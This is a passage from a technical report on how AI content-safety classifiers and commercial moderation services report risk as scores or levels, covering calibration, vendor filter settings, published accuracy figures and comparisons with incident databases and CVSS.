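Those examples should also have a realistic share of harmful content. Half the items in Hu's benchmark are harmful. If a guard's scores are calibrated on such a mixture, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the item is harmful. On a platform where 2% of items are harmful, the odds fall to 9 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.18, a probability of about 16%. A user who wants to block only items with a probability of harm above 50% should not block this one, even though the guard looked perfectly calibrated in testing.

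Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so it can't help a guard that ranks items badly. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Hu also asked the general models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. These coarse ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models, but the token probabilities better predicted which answers were wrong. A platform that sends doubtful items to human reviewers would therefore do better with the token probabilities, even if their values need correcting.

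Some classifiers' scores are almost all 0 or 1, which leaves little for recalibration to correct. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that answers immediately with one that reasons first. The immediate guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the probabilities were at 0 or 1, so its score was effectively a two-level label. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless items, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. FlexGuard also reasons first but avoids this problem by writing its score as a number.

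Developers can also train for calibration directly. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a guard that estimates a response's risk from its first few tokens, so that a platform can step in before the model finishes writing. The guard learns to predict risk estimates based on the probabilities of what the model might write next, rather than a single safe/unsafe label.

### A few probabilities that can be checked

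Kumar and colleagues argue for binning because it makes a classifier's stated probabilities possible to check, a reason that doesn't depend on raters or noise. When a classifier can output any number from 0 to 1, hardly any two items share a score, so nobody can measure how often items scored exactly 0.2137 are harmful. If it can output only ten probabilities, anyone with enough labeled items can check each one. For a level with a stated probability of 0.2, a random sample of 400 labeled items from that level gives the true rate of harm to within about 4 percentage points.

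The method takes three steps, each using a separate part of a labeled sample. The first fits a smooth curve that converts raw scores to probabilities. The second chooses cut points that put equal numbers of items in each level. The third replaces every score in a level with the curve's average probability for that level. Counting the harmful items in each level would be simpler but noisier. For *B* levels and a tolerated error of ε, the number of labels needed grows roughly as B/ε² with counting and as B + 1/ε² with this method. On a standard set of small images, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of counting.

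Merging the four-score classifier's scores into two levels, with stated probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, makes it perfectly calibrated. This improves some users' decisions and worsens others'. The user with a threshold of 0.15 now blocks the responses that had scored 0.1, which is correct because 20% of them are harmful. A user with a threshold of 0.28 should allow those responses and block the ones that had scored 0.4, of which 30% are harmful. This user would have done so with the original scores, but now allows both groups because their shared level has a stated probability of 0.25.

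With ten or more levels, the loss is usually small. By the earlier formula for evenly spread scores, ten equal levels raise the Brier score by only 0.5%. But the position of the cut points still matters. If 97% of a platform's items score below 0.1, ten levels with equal numbers of items would have all nine cut points below 0.1. That would suit a cautious user, but the top level would run from below 0.1 up to 1, so a user with a threshold of 0.5 could not use the levels to separate items above it from those below. To serve that user, a vendor would need to add cut points at higher scores and collect extra labels there.

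The argument also supports only levels with a stated probability, and the check holds only for similar content judged under the same policy. A vendor that publishes these probabilities can still provide the underlying score. Customers with their own labeled data can then set a threshold at any score, and other customers can rely on the verified levels.

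## How deployed products and incident databases use levels

Most commercial filters return either scores or levels, but Google Cloud's return both. Vendors' documentation shows what customers receive and which settings they can change, but it can't show whether finer scores would improve customers' decisions. That depends on each customer's content and on how serious each kind of mistake is for them.

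### What five vendors return

Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), OpenAI and the moderation company Hive rate content separately for each category, such as hate or violence. The last column of the table shows what happens under the default settings.

| Service | What it rates | Levels | Finer score | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Harm probability | 4 | No | None for Gemini 2.5 and later |
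| Google Cloud (Vertex AI) | Harm probability and severity | 4 each | Yes, both from 0 to 1 | None from Gemini 2.5 Flash on |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Severity | 8 for text (4 on request), 4 for images | No | None |
| Filters on Azure OpenAI models | Severity | 4 | No | Blocks medium and high |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence | 4 | No | Blocks medium and high |
| Newer Bedrock API | Strength of match | 6 | No | None |
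| OpenAI moderation | Confidence | 2 | Yes, from 0 to 1 | None |
| Hive, text | Severity | 4, or 2 in some categories | No | Acts on level 3, marks levels 1 and 2 for review |
| Hive, images | Confidence | None | Yes, from 0 to 1 | Marks scores from 0.7 to 0.9 for review |

Some of these entries are uncertain. Google Cloud's guide gives "off" as the default for recent models, but its instructions for one type of request still give "medium and above". The guide's default method uses both probability and severity, but the default in Google Cloud's *SafetySetting* reference uses probability alone. The default for Bedrock Guardrails comes from another company's documentation, Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, which describes the baseline in AWS's console. Google blocks some content, such as material that endangers children, whatever setting the customer chooses, including "none".

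A rating's name can be a poor guide to how it works, as in the newer Bedrock API. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes numeric severity scores for which customers can set their own thresholds. The only possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the scale has just six levels. AWS's *Score definitions* defines "severity" as how strongly the content matches the description of a category. A schoolyard insult might therefore score 1 because it matches the description of an insult perfectly, although it does little harm.

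Hive's levels have a similar problem, because in its yes-or-no categories level 3 means only that something is present. A message containing a phone number gets a 3 in that category, and a violent threat gets a 3 for violence. A platform that sorted messages by their highest level in any category would rank the two equally. Even within the violence category, the levels depend partly on likelihood. "I will" followed by a serious violent act is level 3, but "I might" followed by the same act is level 2.

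### An unlikely but grave response and a certain but mild one

Suppose a chatbot gives two responses. The first has a 5% chance of containing usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and a severity of 0.9. The second is almost certainly a crude insult, with a harm probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.1. Here is what three filters would do if each blocked "medium" and above:

| Filter uses | Possible nerve-agent instructions | Crude insult |
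|---|---|---|
| Probability only | Allows | Blocks |
| Severity only | Blocks | Allows |
| Either one | Blocks | Blocks |

The first filter does not reliably stop the worst content, though a customer might expect it to. If failing to block the instructions is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless response, the threshold for blocking is a probability of about 0.1%, and a 5% chance is far above it.

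Even the strictest setting, which blocks "low" and above, may not help the customer. In one of Google Cloud's sample outputs, a probability score of 0.23 for sexual content is rated "negligible", and no setting blocks "negligible" content. If the same cut point applies to other categories and the scores are calibrated, the filter isn't strict enough for anyone who considers missing harmful content more than about 3.4 times as bad as blocking harmless content. The Google Cloud console offers only filters that use the probability score and ignore severity.

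The API's either-one method catches the nerve-agent instructions, but it doesn't weigh probability and severity against each other. In the samples, a severity of 0.285 is labeled "low" and 0.308 "medium", so "medium" seems to start at about 0.3. If that holds in every category, the method would block a response with a probability of 0.01 and a severity of 0.31, but allow one with a probability of 0.22 and a severity of 0.28. Multiplying the two scores gives the allowed response about 20 times the expected harm of the blocked one. Cox found the same kind of reversal in risk matrices. A customer who receives both scores can avoid it by multiplying them, provided the severity score is on roughly a ratio scale.

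A filter based only on severity has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the classifier's confidence. With Microsoft's levels, for example, a customer can't treat an uncertain "high" rating differently from a clear one.

### What customers can and can't change

Four levels give a customer three fixed cut points to choose from. On Azure, customers can choose a different cut point for each category, apply it to prompts or responses, and decide whether the filter blocks content or only labels it. The filter returns a level and whether it acted, but no score. Customers can override the controls for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but only Microsoft-approved customers can delete some of them.

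A more serious limit is that one level can cover very different content. Microsoft's definition of "medium" violence includes both historical references to the Holocaust that don't endorse it and instructions for violent acts that could cause mass harm. A company that makes history lessons would want to allow the first and block the second, but no setting of the violence filter does both. A finer score might not help, because the definitions put both kinds of content at the same severity. The company needs another category or a second check. For example, it could have the violence filter label content without blocking it, then send everything at "medium" to an AI judge with a rubric written for history lessons.

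Finer levels would sometimes help. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes an eight-level scale for text, in which level 4 violence includes violent threats and fantasies, and level 5 includes direct instructions for harming particular people. The four-level version merges levels 4 and 5, so customers who use it can't rely on the level to separate instructions, which they might act on, from fantasies, which they might leave to a reviewer.

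The order of the levels can also be questionable. Microsoft's "low" level for hate includes positive descriptions of identity groups and content that protects them, along with stereotypes and prejudiced views. A customer who blocks "low" and above may block people defending a minority. Hive's *Text Moderation* guide puts text that denounces slurs at level 2 for hate, the same level as degrading comments. The classifiers may handle such cases more sensibly than their definitions suggest, but a customer who sees only the level can't tell whether the content defends a group or attacks it.

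The names of the settings can also mislead. On Azure, a threshold of "high" blocks only the most severe content. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter strength of "high" blocks content rated low, medium or high. Someone who moved from AWS to Azure and kept the setting at "high" would go from the strictest filter to the loosest setting other than off. Microsoft's own table wrongly describes "low" as the least restrictive setting and "high" as the most restrictive.

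Scores give customers more freedom, but providers can put conditions on access to them. With Google Cloud's filters off, the API returns no ratings. A separate setting returns the scores without blocking anything, but not every customer can use it. A customer without access could set the filter to block only "high" content, then apply a stricter rule to the scores of the content that gets through.

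Levels may have one advantage when a vendor updates its classifier. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, and warns that customers who rely on its scores may have to recalibrate their policies. A vendor that returns levels could move its cut points with each update, so that "medium" kept roughly the same meaning and customers didn't have to change anything. None of the five vendors promises this in its guide. Google Cloud instead avoids the problem by leaving the adjustable filter unchanged for each model version it has released.

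### What vendors publish about accuracy

None of the vendor documents cited here gives the accuracy or calibration of each level, so a customer can read the definition of "medium" but can't tell from these documents how often content rated "medium" fits it.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy for each category as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from strict to loose. A perfect ranking scores 1. OpenAI ran these tests when it released the model in September 2024, so they don't cover newer kinds of content.

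| Broad category | AUPRC | Narrower category | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening harassment | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening hate | 0.711 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 | Violent illicit advice | 0.725 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Self-harm instructions | 0.673 |
| Sexual | 0.950 | Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic violence | 0.822 |

In every row, the model does worse on the narrower category, which is usually the more serious one. That should worry a platform that cares most about severe harm, but part of the gap may come from the measure. A classifier that ranks items at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of items that belong to the category, so rare categories have a lower baseline. Threatening harassment is presumably rarer than harassment in general. OpenAI doesn't give the shares, so readers can't tell from the table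 how much of the gap is due to rarity.

The AUPRC also can't show whether the scores are calibrated. It depends only on the order of the items, so squaring every score would leave it unchanged while turning a 0.5 into a 0.25. Kivlichan announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the scores represent the probability of a policy violation more accurately than before, but the 2026 document has no calibration figures to support this. For images, Hive claims only that its confidence scores correlate with the probability that an image belongs in a category, which can be true even if the scores are far too high or too low.

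Customers can fill some of these gaps themselves. A Google Cloud customer could save the levels and scores for a sample of responses and have people label which ones were harmful. The customer could then find the best decision rule using levels and the best one using scores, and compare how serious their mistakes are on a second sample. This would show whether finer scores improve that customer's decisions. The test would need extra responses near the decision threshold, because the two rules will agree about most of the others.

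A product's default settings are another reason to test it. Hive's *Customize Thresholds for Model Classifications* describes a dashboard that, by default, acts automatically only on level 3 text and marks levels 1 and 2 for human review. For hate, level 1 includes neutral mentions of hateful ideology and level 2 includes negative stereotypes. On a busy platform, harmless discussions of history may fill the review queue. The platform can move the slider to leave out level 1, but it can't use the levels to put the worst level 2 posts first.

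### Levels for incidents that have already happened

Product filters rate content before anyone knows what it will lead to, while incident databases record harm that someone has reported as having already happened. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to assign harm levels to incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI.

A model rating a reported incident doesn't have to guess whether a response might injure someone if the report describes the injury. But the rating can still be wrong if the report is inaccurate or incomplete. If a victim dies after an early news story is published, a model that reads only that story will rate the incident too low, and so will any person who checks the rating against the same story. To catch the error, someone would have to look for later reports.

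We also can't use incident levels to tell whether a filter's levels predict harm. Suppose a database contains 40 severe incidents that began with a chatbot response rated "medium". To estimate the risk of a "medium" response, we would also need to know how many such responses led to no harm, and incident databases don't record those. Similarly, a rise in severe incidents from one year to the next could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention.

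### Rating the same software flaws twice

Computer security has used severity levels for much longer. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software, and companies use it to help decide which to fix first. In version 3.1, a rater answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker has to log in and whether a victim has to do something. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10 with one decimal place. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and 9.0 and up are "critical".

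The decimal place can make the scores look more precise than they are. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a system from the internet, without logging in, can score 9.8. If a second rater decides that a victim has to click on something first, but otherwise gives the same answers, the score falls to 8.8 and the flaw moves from "critical" to "high".

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users. Raters answered some of the CVSS questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings than they had the first time.

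The 68% is the share of people who changed at least one rating, not the share of ratings that changed. If each person rated four flaws and had a 25% chance of changing each rating, 68% of people would change at least one. Even so, the result suggests that replacing one broad judgment with several narrow questions may not make harm ratings consistent. That approach may have worked for the clinicians who rated chatbots with a 30-item form, but narrow questions help only if raters answer them the same way each time.

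Most of the people surveyed knew that CVSS had problems but still found it useful. It is reasonable to use it to decide which flaws to look at first, because a flaw scored 8.8 instead of 9.8 will still be near the top of the list. Relying on it is harder to defend if a company's rules require an urgent fix for "critical" flaws but not for "high" ones, since a single doubtful answer in the scoring can determine whether the fix is urgent.
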